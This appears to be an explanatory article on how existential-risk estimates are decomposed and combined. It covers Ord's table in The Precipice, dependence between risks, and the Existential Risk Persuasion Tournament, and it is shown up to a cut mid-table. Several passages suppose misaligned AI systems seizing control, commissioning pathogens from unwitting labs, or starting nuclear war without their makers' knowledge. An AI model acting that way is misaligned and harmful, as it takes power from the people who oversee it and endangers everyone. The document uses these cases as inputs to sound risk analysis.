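# How existential risk models handle interactions between AI misalignment and other catastrophic risks

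## How existential risk is split into parts, and how the parts can interact

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of control over the future. Researchers who estimate the risk of such a catastrophe often split it into parts, such as misaligned AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. They estimate each part and combine the estimates into a figure for total risk, which is the probability that at least one of the listed catastrophes happens in a given period, often a century. The parts also affect one another. A war could hasten or delay advanced AI, an AI system could turn a pathogen into a weapon, and an aligned AI system might help prevent both wars and pandemics.

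An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Most estimates of misalignment risk are about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Loss of control is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent and the systems leave humanity little of its potential.

### Existential catastrophe, extinction and global catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term existential risk into use in 2002. His definition covers only disasters from which humanity could never recover, so *Existential Risks* classes a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, as endurable. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) sorted the irrecoverable outcomes into four classes. Humanity might go extinct early, survive without ever reaching technological maturity, reach maturity in an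 irreparably flawed form, or reach it in good condition and then ruin its prospects. The concept extends beyond extinction because, as Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a permanent worldwide dictatorship, or a nuclear war that left a small population at subsistence level for good, could be about as bad.

Global catastrophe is a looser term, and proposed thresholds for it vary widely. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the academic literature, cites one proposal that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another that sets it at the death of 10% of the world's population, roughly eighty times as many people. The forecasting questions in the cases that follow use a version of the higher threshold, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

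Premature extinction is an existential catastrophe, on the usual assumption that humanity's future would have been worth having. But some existential catastrophes would not be global catastrophes, as MichaelA (2020) shows in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*. For example, a population might willingly lock itself into a deeply flawed ideology, with no spike in deaths and nobody aware that anything had gone wrong. A question about deaths would also fail to capture a bloodless takeover by AI systems. Humanity could recover from most global catastrophes, so those would not be existential.

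Estimates for different categories of catastrophe cannot simply be added. Suppose there is a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI and a 3% chance that an engineered pandemic kills a tenth of humanity. The sum, 13%, is not the probability of any event anyone has defined, since humanity could recover from many of the pandemics in the 3%. Slips of this kind occur even in careful work. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports Toby Ord's one-in-ten figure for unaligned AI as a likelihood of extinction, but Ord was estimating existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis's *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* points to a model of pandemic research in which each pandemic has a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". It is unclear whether that is the probability of the catastrophe itself or only of the danger of it.

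The period also needs a careful definition. Ord assigns a catastrophe to the century in which humanity passes the point of no return, even if the damage comes later, whereas a question about deaths within five years excludes later deaths. Adding risks into a total also treats them as equally bad. *Total existential risk*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, defends this by arguing that the difference between collapse and extinction is small compared with how far both fall short of a flourishing future. The entry makes an exception for catastrophes that create astronomical amounts of suffering.

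### Splitting by cause and splitting by step

A decomposition by cause sorts catastrophes by what brings them about. The best-known example is Ord's table in *The Precipice* (2020), which lists each hazard in its own row and gives a total risk of about one in six. Such a list lets readers ask which risk is largest, and critics object to this comparison. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises researchers, including Ord, for treating the hazards as nearly independent and then organising funding and training around them as separate causes.

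A decomposition by step takes a single risk and breaks it into a chain of conditions that must all hold. The analyst estimates each condition on the assumption that the earlier ones have come true, and multiplies:

P(C₁ and C₂ and C₃) = P(C₁) × P(C₂ given C₁) × P(C₃ given C₁ and C₂)

Poppinfresh (2022), in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, splits the risk from great-power war into chains of events. In one, great powers must fight, one of them must use nuclear weapons, the exchange must cause a severe nuclear winter, and civilisation must then fail to recover. Poppinfresh estimates about a 35% chance of a serious direct conflict before 2100, and perhaps a 5% chance that a large nuclear exchange would cause a severe nuclear winter. Across all pathways, the estimated chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war is between 1% and 2%. Poppinfresh expects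 more research to change some of the inputs by a factor of ten.

The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* defines two logical forms that correspond to the two decompositions. A chain of steps is conjunctive, meaning that disaster requires every condition to hold, so it is no more likely than the least likely condition. A list of causes is disjunctive, meaning that any one condition is enough, so disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition. Writers on AI risk have used both forms. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith treats catastrophe from power-seeking AI as requiring six conditions to all be true, while Nate Soares describes several conditions that would each be enough for ruin.

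The estimated risk depends heavily on whether a model treats disaster as requiring several conditions to hold together or as reachable by any of several routes. If disaster requires six conditions, each with an 80% probability given that the earlier ones hold, the risk is 26%. If any of six independent routes could lead to disaster, each with a 20% probability, the risk is 74%. Neither set of inputs looks extreme, and an analyst can push the first estimate down by thinking of more conditions or the second up by thinking of more routes.

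Conjunctive models can also go wrong by multiplying probabilities that were each estimated in isolation. If six conditions each have an 80% chance taken alone, the chance that all six hold could be anywhere from zero to 80%. It is 80% when they all depend on the same underlying fact, so that either all hold or all fail. Multiplying the six estimates gives 26%, which is correct only if each estimate already assumes that the earlier conditions hold, or if the conditions are independent.

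Real disasters mix the forms, as in the same EA Forum entry's pattern (C₁ and C₂) or C₃. For AI, C₁ might be a misaligned system of moderate ability, C₂ a laboratory that fails to check what it manufactures, and C₃ a far more capable misaligned system that does not need a laboratory. The biosecurity failure is then one step in an AI risk, although a table organized by cause would list it under pandemics.

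### Combining the parts

Suppose the parts are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one catastrophe tells us nothing about the probability of another. Humanity escapes a risk of probability p with probability 1 − p, and escapes all of them with the product of those terms. Total risk is what remains:

total risk = 1 − Π(1 − p)

where Π means that the terms for all the listed risks are multiplied together.

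Whatever the dependence, two limits hold. The total is at least as large as the largest part, because whenever that catastrophe happens, at least one has happened. It is at most the sum of the parts, because addition counts twice every future in which two of them occur. For two risks the exact rule is P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), so everything turns on the overlap. With risks of 10% and 3%:

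| Relation between the two risks | Overlap | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| They exclude each other | 0% | 13% |
| They are independent | 0.3% | 12.7% |
| The 3% risk lies wholly inside the 10% risk | 3% | 10% |

For small risks, the total under independence is close to the upper limit, so correcting an assumption of independence can raise the total only slightly (here by 0.3 points) but can lower it noticeably (by 2.7). Larger risks allow larger corrections in both directions. For risks of 50% and 40%, the upper limit is 90%, the total under independence is 70%, and the lower limit is 50%.

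Humanity can go extinct only once, so whether two risks overlap in a table depends on what its rows measure. A row of 3% for pandemics could mean the chance that a pandemic would end humanity's prospects if nothing else did so first. Rows defined this way overlap, and the product formula combines them when the risks are independent. The row could also mean the chance that a pandemic is the recorded cause. In that case, an attribution rule, which a model or forecasting question uses to decide which cause a catastrophe counts under, assigns each catastrophe to one row, and the total is the sum of the rows. If the risks above are independent and the rule divides the 0.3% overlap equally, the rows become 9.85% and 2.85%, which still add up to 12.7%. Problems arise when a table mixes the two meanings or when nobody has stated an attribution rule.

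The limits also assume that the probability for each part already averages over everything else that might happen. Suppose misaligned AI carries a risk of 8% in a peaceful century and 18% in one with a great-power war, and that such a war has a 20% chance. The entry for AI should then be the weighted average, 10%. A forecaster who assumes peace and enters 8% has omitted the effect of war, and no rule for combining the rows can correct that.

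The table may leave out some catastrophes. Brennan (2019), in *Combination existential risks*, imagines a nuclear war that spares only New Zealand, after which a pandemic and a run of natural disasters shrink the remaining population until it dies out. None of these events would have ended humanity alone. The EA Forum's *Compound existential risk* adopts the idea and notes that the component events need not be existential risks themselves. If the table's rows for nuclear war and pandemics cover only events that would be existential catastrophes by themselves, neither row includes Brennan's case, and the true total can exceed the sum of the rows. It is unclear how much probability such cases add. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it realistic to expect one catastrophe to trigger or worsen others, but still regards total extinction as a very high bar, even for several threats together.

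### Five kinds of interaction

The interactions between AI misalignment and other risks fall into five kinds:

1. Another catastrophe changes the chance of misaligned AI. In one of Brennan's scenarios climate change raises international tension, the tension starts an AI arms race, and somebody deploys a misaligned superintelligence.
2. AI raises another risk. AI could speed up bioscience faster than governments learn to oversee it, which ÓhÉigeartaigh lists among the plausible routes to global catastrophe.
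3. Misaligned AI uses another hazard as its means. Brennan describes a misaligned system that commissions a virus from a laboratory whose staff do not recognise what they are making.
4. Aligned AI lowers other risks. PreventionWeb's *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse* suggests that AI may help reduce the danger from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and solar flares.
5. A common cause moves several risks at once. A war between great powers could bring on a nuclear winter, push rivals to rush military AI into service, and end cooperation against pandemics.

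A pandemic could fall under several of these headings, and where it is counted affects how the risks add up. When people use AI to design a pathogen, the AI may be doing just what its users intend, and the deaths count toward the risk from engineered pandemics. When a misaligned system orders the pathogen, most analysts would call the result an AI catastrophe, but a question that asks only about deaths from pathogens would count it too. Adding the two answers then counts the same future twice. In the extreme case, where a misaligned AI causes every pandemic catastrophe, the pandemic risk is already included in the AI risk, and the total is 10% rather than 13%.

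AI can raise other risks without being very advanced. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) hypothesizes that AI's documented effects on the balance of power and information security make known existential risks more likely. A risk factor in this sense raises the probability of existential catastrophe without being one itself. ALLFED, a group that studies food supply after global disasters, gives AI as an example in *systemic cascading and compound risks* because it could heighten nuclear tensions and lower the barriers to engineering bioweapons. These are arguments that causal paths exist, and estimating how much they raise the probability of catastrophe requires separate evidence.

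The sign of an interaction is often as uncertain as its size. International tension makes treaties harder to reach and encourages states to gamble on dangerous weapons. Poppinfresh thinks it may also lower risk, because rivals may invest more in defensive technology and a divided world is less likely to make the same policy mistake everywhere. Poppinfresh could not determine which effects were larger and left the whole pathway out of the numerical model. That is defensible, but the resulting 1% to 2% includes nothing for a tense peace in which states race to build AI. The claim that aligned AI could reduce other risks is similarly unsettled. PreventionWeb summarises a study that ranks AI as most likely the gravest of four hazards and finds that it may also reduce others, but the summary gives no figure for the reduction.

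### Dependence between events and correlation between estimates

Two catastrophes are dependent if one occurring would change the probability of the other. The link can be causal, as when a war starts an AI race, or evidential. Ord draws this distinction for changes in a single risk over time. In his example, emissions cuts made climate change less dangerous, whereas better evidence on how strongly the climate responds to emissions showed that the danger had been smaller all along. An evidential link between two risks could arise if a disaster with engineered pathogens was evidence that governments handle powerful technologies badly. That would be a reason to expect worse from AI, even if the disaster caused no AI accident.

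Estimates of two risks can be correlated across forecasters even if no forecaster thinks the risks are linked. In a survey, people who give high probabilities for AI catastrophe may also give high probabilities for pandemics, perhaps because they are gloomier in general or because they read the same authors. Suppose one forecaster gives 10% for AI catastrophe and 3% for pandemics, and another gives 1% and 0.3%. Their estimates are perfectly correlated, yet each may believe the risks are independent. Conversely, every member of a panel could give 10% and 3%, so that the estimates show no correlation, while believing that one catastrophe would make the other much more likely.

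Averaging the two forecasters' estimates can make the risks dependent, even though each forecaster treats them as independent. A reader who cannot tell which forecaster is right, and gives each equal weight, should take news of an AI catastrophe as evidence for the more pessimistic forecaster, and should then worry more about pandemics. The effect on the total is small here. Combining each forecaster's figures first and then averaging gives 7.00%, while averaging first and then applying the independence formula gives 7.06%.

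## The Precipice: a table of separate risks and one total

Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, published *The Precipice* in March 2020. In its sixth chapter, he estimates the chance that each of several hazards will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, and gives one figure for all of them together. Aird (2020) copied the figures into a public database of existential risk estimates.

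| Hazard | Ord's odds | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
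| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| *Total natural risk* | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| *Total anthropogenic risk* | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |
| *Total existential risk* | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

Some rows are broad. According to Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), "other anthropogenic risks" covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. "Other environmental damage" includes overpopulation, loss of biodiversity and the exhaustion of critical resources. Ord leaves naturally arising pandemics out of his total for natural risk because modern society has changed how easily diseases emerge and spread.

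In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *#72*), Ord described these numbers as his own subjective estimates. He did not derive them from a model, and he did not expect readers to feel compelled to accept them. But he thought it would be almost irresponsible to write a whole book on these risks and describe their size only in words.

### Recombining the rows

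The rows sum to 19.0% if the natural hazards are counted once. If the risks are independent, the product formula gives 17.8%. The total cannot be lower than 10%, the risk in the AI row.

Ord's total, 1 in 6, is slightly below the figure for independence, which is 17.8%, or about 1 in 5.6. Simple addition gives 19.0%, or about 1 in 5.3. Rounded to whole numbers, these become 1 in 6 and 1 in 5, so Ord may have assumed independence and rounded the result. But he also rounded the estimates for the individual risks, so a modest overlap between them would fit his total just as well.

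The uncertainty in the rows is much larger than any of these differences. Ord's caption to the table warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Applying that factor to every row at once gives the following range:

| Rows | Lower limit (largest row) | Independent | Upper limit (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All divided by 3 | 3.3% | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| As published | 10% | 17.8% | 19.0% |
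| All multiplied by 3 | 30% | 47.2% | 57.0% |

With the low estimates, adding the rows gives nearly the same total as assuming the risks are independent, but the two totals differ by about ten percentage points with the high estimates.

Aird doubts that anyone can know these probabilities even to within a factor of three, except perhaps for well-studied hazards such as asteroids. The 10% estimate for AI could also be a hundred times too high, though it cannot be a hundred times too low. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that an estimate of 2% for AI would not be very different from his own and would justify much the same actions. Yet putting 2% in the AI row lowers the total under independence from 17.8% to 10.5%. That drop is about six times the difference between adding the risks and treating them as independent.

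At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 from several causes and in total. Aird lists median answers of 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for nanotechnology weapons, 4% for wars, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear wars, along with three much smaller risks. These sum to 17.6%, which may count nuclear wars twice, but the median answer for total extinction risk was 19%. A total cannot exceed the sum of a complete list of parts, so some participants may have had other hazards in mind. It is also possible that each participant's answers were consistent but the medians were not, since the median of the totals need not equal the sum of the medians.

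### What the AI row includes

Ord's 10% for AI is the product of two estimates. He gives a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. He thinks the 50% is close to the typical view among AI experts. To support the 20%, he points out that the people trying to align AI with human values find the work extremely difficult and are not very hopeful.

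The AI row measures loss of control, which need not involve extinction. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that even an AI system that had gone badly wrong might not kill everyone, since humans could be the most interesting thing within its reach. Humanity would still have lost its potential, because the survivors would live under the system's control. If a misaligned system took permanent control and later released a deadly pathogen, the catastrophe would therefore count in the AI row. Ord's definition does not settle where to count a pathogen that the system released to take control.

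It is also unclear which kinds of AI catastrophe the 10% covers. Aird distinguishes five:

- AI systems that are not trying to do what their operators want, including systems that plan to seize power.
- Systems that are trying to do what their operators want but make catastrophic mistakes.
- Systems that serve their operators faithfully and harm everyone else, for example by helping a would-be dictator.
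- Systems that pursue the values people believe they hold, when people would hold different values after reflection.
- Systems with no goals of their own that make the world more dangerous as a side effect, for example by destabilising nuclear strategy.

Ord concentrates on a system that seizes control, which he considers the most plausible existential risk from AI. He also mentions a gradual transfer of power to AI systems and the deliberate misuse of very powerful ones. Aird sees three ways to read Ord's 1 in 10 estimate. It could cover all five kinds. It could cover only some because Ord thinks the rest are negligible, although his table includes a risk of one in a billion. Or it could cover only some while the rest are substantial but have no estimate.

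If the AI row covers all five kinds, it probably overlaps with others. A nuclear war that began because AI had destabilised deterrence would count under both AI and nuclear war, and a permanent dictatorship maintained by obedient AI would also count as a dystopian scenario under "other anthropogenic risks". If the row covers only systems that seize control, the table may leave something out. Aird tentatively suggests that none of the first four kinds is more important than the other three combined. If that is right and Ord's 10% covers only the first kind, the other three would add at least another 10 percentage points. The total under independence would then rise from 17.8% to about 27%, assuming no other row already included them. The scope of the AI row could therefore matter far more than the rule for combining the rows.

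### A shared response to separate risks

Ord assumes in his 1 in 6 estimate that people will respond to these dangers. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he would put the risk this century at about 1 in 3 if humanity kept mostly ignoring them. He compares this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He expects humanity to remove one bullet, and thinks a really serious effort could remove both. He expects humanity to respond partly because near misses with AI and biotechnology are likely to alert people before an existential catastrophe.

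A shared response makes the risks dependent. As an extreme case, suppose there is an even chance that humanity ignores all the risks, which doubles the risk in every row, or deals with them all, which reduces every row to zero. Each row still averages Ord's figure, but the total risk is 33.5% if humanity ignores the risks and zero if it deals with them. The overall risk is therefore 16.8%, compared with 17.8% if the risks are independent.

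These results are very close to Ord's 1 in 3 and 1 in 6, but that is only weak evidence of how he reached them, since his figures are round and he did not describe such a calculation. In the example, even this extreme dependence lowers the total by only one percentage point, but it has a much larger effect on what one catastrophe would imply about the others. Anyone who learned that engineered pathogens had caused a catastrophe could infer that humanity was in the half of futures where it ignored the risks, and where the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% instead of 10%.

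### Great-power war as a risk factor

War between great powers has no row in the table. Ord treats it as a risk factor, and measures its importance by asking how much lower total existential risk would be without it. His guess is that about a tenth of the risk would disappear:

contribution of war = total risk − total risk without great-power war

= 16.7% − 15.0% = 1.7 percentage points

This 1.7-point contribution from great-power war is about seventeen times the row for nuclear war. Even if every nuclear catastrophe in that row resulted from a great-power war, eliminating such wars would lower the row by only 0.1 points. The remaining 1.6 points must come from other rows. Ord's explanation is that a world without the threat of great-power war would have more international cooperation and build fewer weapons. Most of the contribution presumably comes through AI, engineered pandemics and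 the two broad anthropogenic rows, because the others are too small to account for it.

The table therefore already includes the interaction. Each row is an average over futures with and without a great-power war, so adding war as a separate 1.7% row would count the same catastrophes twice. The less likely a war is, the more it must raise the total risk to account for those 1.7 percentage points. With Poppinfresh's 35% chance of a serious direct conflict before 2100, Ord's figures imply a total risk of 15.0% without a war and 19.8% with one.

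Ord describes the comparison in two ways that could give different answers. In the book he asks how much risk would disappear if you *knew* that the great powers would not fight. In the interview he imagines pressing a button that prevents them from fighting. Knowing there will be no war is also evidence that governments are cooperating well, which would suggest lower risk from AI and pandemics whether or not the absence of war was the cause. Pressing the button provides no such evidence, so it is the better guide to how much peacemaking could reduce risk, and it probably gives the smaller estimate.

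The contributions of different risk factors can overlap, so they may not add up to the total. Suppose one percentage point of risk arises only when a great-power war and severe climate change coincide. Preventing either would eliminate that whole percentage point, so each factor's contribution includes it. Preventing both would reduce this risk no further than preventing one.

Ord also treats climate change as a risk factor. He guesses that it contributes between 0.1 and 1 percentage point in this way, compared with 0.1 points as a direct cause. He suggests that climate change puts pressure on governments and international relations, which uses up the capacity to deal with other problems, and that this might raise the largest risks by about a tenth. Raising the AI and engineered pandemic rows by a tenth would add about 1.2 points, slightly above the top of his range.

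Ord is more sceptical of what he calls double catastrophes, in which two disasters together cause an existential catastrophe that neither would cause alone. If each disaster has a 1 in 100 chance and they are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. Double catastrophes therefore add much risk only if the disasters are correlated, and Ord had found it hard to construct a case with a large effect. One of his examples is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme climate change that would make another risk ten times greater. If the other risk is natural pandemics, at 1 in 10,000, this adds less than 0.005 percentage points to total risk. If it is engineered pandemics, the same multiplier adds 1.5 percentage points. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, pointed out to him that an interaction matters mainly when it affects one of the large risks in the table.

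There is no strong evidence for any of these multipliers, and Ord said he was open to others making more alarming cases. He noted that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk consider climate change a much greater existential risk than he does, largely because of its indirect effects. He also worries that people could use the concept of a risk factor to justify work they already wanted to do, since almost any worthwhile cause reduces existential risk a little. They might then neglect the specific hazards where extra effort would achieve most.

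### Why the same cut is worth more on a larger risk

In Appendix D of the book Ord works out a less obvious consequence of combining independent risks. Let S be the probability that humanity survives all of them with its potential intact:

S = Π(1 − p)

Suppose some effort reduces risk *i* from pᵢ to pᵢ − d. The factor for that risk rises from 1 − pᵢ to 1 − pᵢ + d, and the other factors stay the same. Therefore:

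increase in S = d × S / (1 − pᵢ)

The term S / (1 − pᵢ) is the probability of surviving all the other risks. Preventing a pandemic secures humanity's future only if AI or something else does not destroy it anyway. A cut to the largest risk is worth the most because the risks that remain are smaller. For two risks *i* and *j*, the ratio between the benefits of the same cut is:

benefit of cutting *i* / benefit of cutting *j* = (1 − pⱼ) / (1 − pᵢ)

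| Larger risk | Smaller risk | Value of the same cut to the larger risk, relative to the smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3% | 1.07 |
| 20% | 1% | 1.24 |
| 90% | 3.3% | 9.7 |

On Ord's figures, cutting AI risk by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by 0.91 points, while the same cut to engineered pandemic risk raises it by 0.85 points. This advantage shrinks as AI risk falls, and disappears when the two risks are equal. It is much larger for someone who puts AI risk at 90%, because they expect that nine times out of ten, AI would destroy humanity's potential even if a pandemic were prevented.

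Elga, Zhu and Griffiths have studied how people allocate resources between risks of this kind. In an online discussion of their work, Adam Elga called the effect counterintuitive. He agreed with Vasco Grilo that it makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero, and added that Ord says the same in Appendix D. Grilo replied that it makes little difference even when the risks are 10%, because the increase in survival is still roughly the sum of the separate risk reductions. He would therefore spend money wherever it reduces risk most per dollar. This is sound advice on Ord's numbers, because a 7% advantage for AI disappears if reducing pandemic risk by one point costs 7% less, and nobody knows the costs nearly that precisely.

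The effect also depends on the risks being independent. If each row counts only the catastrophes attributed to that cause, so that no future is counted twice, cutting any row by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by exactly one point, and the advantage disappears. If some pandemics would occur only in futures where AI had already caused a catastrophe, preventing those pandemics would not raise the chance of survival. Dependence can therefore make a bigger difference than the 7% advantage that Appendix D implies for reducing AI risk over engineered pandemic risk.

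### Criticism of the chapter

Ord's chapter also recommends allocating resources in proportion to each risk's contribution to total risk, if the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which are more tractable. By that rule, AI should receive a hundred times as much as nuclear war and three times as much as engineered pandemics. The condition about tractability is the weak point, because Ord doesn't estimate tractability as he estimates risk in the table. Biosecurity already has some well-understood engineering options, such as better air filtration, while researchers still disagree about what would make a very capable AI system safe. That could justify spending less on AI than its share of the risk suggests, or more if there is valuable early research to do.

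Proportional allocation also makes the choice of rows important. Great-power war contributes 1.7 points by Ord's estimate, more than every row except the largest four, but a funder who went down the table row by row would give nothing to preventing it. Ord wants people to compare risk factors directly with risks, which would avoid this mistake. The post *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* calls his division into natural, anthropogenic and future risks somewhat arbitrary, and describes his approach as closer to analytic philosophy than to empirical science. His treatment of war and climate change answers part of this criticism because it allows one cause to affect many hazards, but it does not supply the evidence needed to estimate how strong those effects are.

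James Fodor's 2020 review of the book put existential risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% over the next hundred years, two hundred times lower than Ord's figure, and the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%. Aird notes that Fodor's AI estimate covers only one route to catastrophe and excludes misuse, so the two AI figures are not fully comparable. Fodor said that people should not take his numbers very seriously and that he offered them mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord. Replacing Ord's two figures with Fodor's lowers the total to about 5.6% if the risks are independent, with almost all of it coming from the rows for "unforeseen" and "other" anthropogenic risks.

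Those two rows contribute 5.3 points, over a quarter of the sum, and deserve more attention than they usually get. Aird found them surprisingly high compared with nuclear war and climate change. Their independence is also the hardest to judge, because nobody can say how an unforeseen risk interacts with a known one. If a future AI system invents a dangerous technology that nobody has imagined, for example, the resulting catastrophe could be counted in either the AI row or the unforeseen row.

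### Ord's revision in 2024

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed how the four best-known risks had changed. He thought climate risk had fallen, thanks to lower expected emissions and better evidence about warming. He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms control treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and a major donor had stopped funding work on nuclear peace. He saw large changes in both directions for pandemics and AI, with no clear overall trend.

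Ord gave no new probabilities. His original figures were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and he did not think any of the four risks had changed that much. The table is therefore poorly suited to tracking changes, particularly those that affect several rows. Suppose events doubled the chance of a great-power war without changing how dangerous such a war would be. The war's contribution to total risk would rise from 1.7 to 3.3 percentage points, bringing the total from 16.7% to 18.3%. Doubling the nuclear row alone would add less than 0.1 points, so a reader who updated only that row would miss nearly all of the change.

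Ord's talk also bears on what the original 10% measured. The book had concentrated on agents that outmanoeuvre their opponents, as the leading game-playing systems did at the time. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which are not inherently agents, so Ord said the scenario no longer applied directly, though he expected that people could build powerful agents from them. He considered the new race between the largest technology companies a bad development and growing government interest in AI safety a good one. On pandemics, he said that language models could help malicious people learn to make pathogens.

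Ord also had new evidence about how humanity responds to warnings, which accounts for the difference between his 1 in 3 and his 1 in 6. He had expected a clear danger to unite people, but found that the unity of the early Covid-19 pandemic lasted only a few months. Spending to prevent future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. Governments took the risks from AI much more seriously after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, even though AI had caused no comparable disaster.

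## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: separate questions for each cause

Ord's table is one person's judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, put similar questions to 169 forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked separately about AI, nuclear weapons and other hazards, and also asked directly about the total risk, so readers can compare the forecasters' estimates for each hazard with their estimates of the total.

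The questions were about deaths rather than lost potential. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000. The longest forecasts ran to 2100, about twenty years before Ord's end.

### How the tournament worked

The institute recruited experts on the risks, along with superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over the next year or two. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but those numbers appear to be swapped. Hadshar's table lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, and the institute's breakdown of the experts adds up to 80: 32 in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate.

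The tournament ran from June to October 2022 in four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and then worked in teams. Later, the experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments. Each team summarised its main arguments in writing, and the institute offered prizes for good explanations. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were supposed to lead the two groups to agree on good predictions, but in most categories they did not agree.

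Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk because feedback is slow. Organizers would have to wait decades to score a forecast about 2100 against the outcome. For questions beyond 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would forecast. Participants scored higher when these predictions were more accurate.

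Suppose a participant thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100, but predicts a median of 0.4% for superforecasters and 3% for experts. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%, so this participant would score very well, and their own 10% forecast would not affect the score. Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting what others think, in the hope that those who do this well also judge the world well. It does not test whether someone's forecasts for the separate risks are consistent with their forecast for the total.

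People with higher scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among the 30 AI experts who answered the question on AI catastrophe, the median was 12%, but among the top-scoring fifth, only five people, it was 3%. For extinction, the medians were 3% and 0.24%. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall, but Hadshar notes that they did so by predicting one another better. They belong to a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so their higher scores may be weak evidence of good judgement about AI.

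### Which question counts an AI-started nuclear war

The nuclear question had an explicit rule for attributing deaths. Deaths count if nuclear weapons are their direct or proximate cause, which includes deaths from a nuclear winter. The weapons are a proximate cause if the catastrophe would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" their substantial involvement within the previous year. If the catastrophe would have been nearly as likely had the weapons unexpectedly failed, they do not count as its cause. A panel of experts would settle disputes.

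The AI question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". The AI doesn't have to be misaligned under this wording. The forecasters also read the word "cause" broadly. One team described a self-improving military cyberweapon that starts a nuclear war without its makers' knowledge. Another cited AI that develops or releases a deadly pathogen, by accident or on purpose. A third included narrow AI systems used in dangerous areas such as warfare and nuclear materials.

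Suppose a misaligned AI system launches nuclear missiles, and a fifth of humanity dies within a year. If the "but for" test applies to both questions, the classification depends on what would have happened without the missiles and what would have happened without the AI:

| Circumstances | Without the missiles | Without the AI | Nuclear question | AI question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI has no other weapon, and nobody else would have launched | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | Counts | Counts |
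| The AI has a pathogen ready in case the missiles fail | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Does not count | Counts |
| A government was about to launch the same missiles | No catastrophe | Catastrophe | Counts | Does not count |
| The AI has a pathogen ready, and a government was about to launch | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Does not count | Does not count |

The first case is the most straightforward, and it counts twice. The teams seem to have understood the questions this way, since they discussed AI-started nuclear wars as a form of AI risk, and the nuclear rule plainly covers those wars too. The second case may be more realistic for a very capable system, which would probably prepare for its first plan to fail. The fourth is contrived, but it shows that two sensible rules can together miss a catastrophe that obviously belongs in the total.

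Pathogens raise the same problem. The institute left them out of the main tournament because its funders worried that the discussion might spread dangerous information, and asked about engineered and natural pathogens in a single survey afterwards. A pathogen designed by a misaligned AI would be an engineered pathogen, but the teams had already treated it as an AI risk. In *Ragnarök Question Series*, Tamay split the risk differently by asking forecasters on the website Metaculus whether AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred.

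### Comparing the parts with the total

The table below gives the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100. Its last three rows compare the sum of the separate forecasts, the total if the risks are independent, and the total the superforecasters gave when the institute asked for it directly.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
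| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
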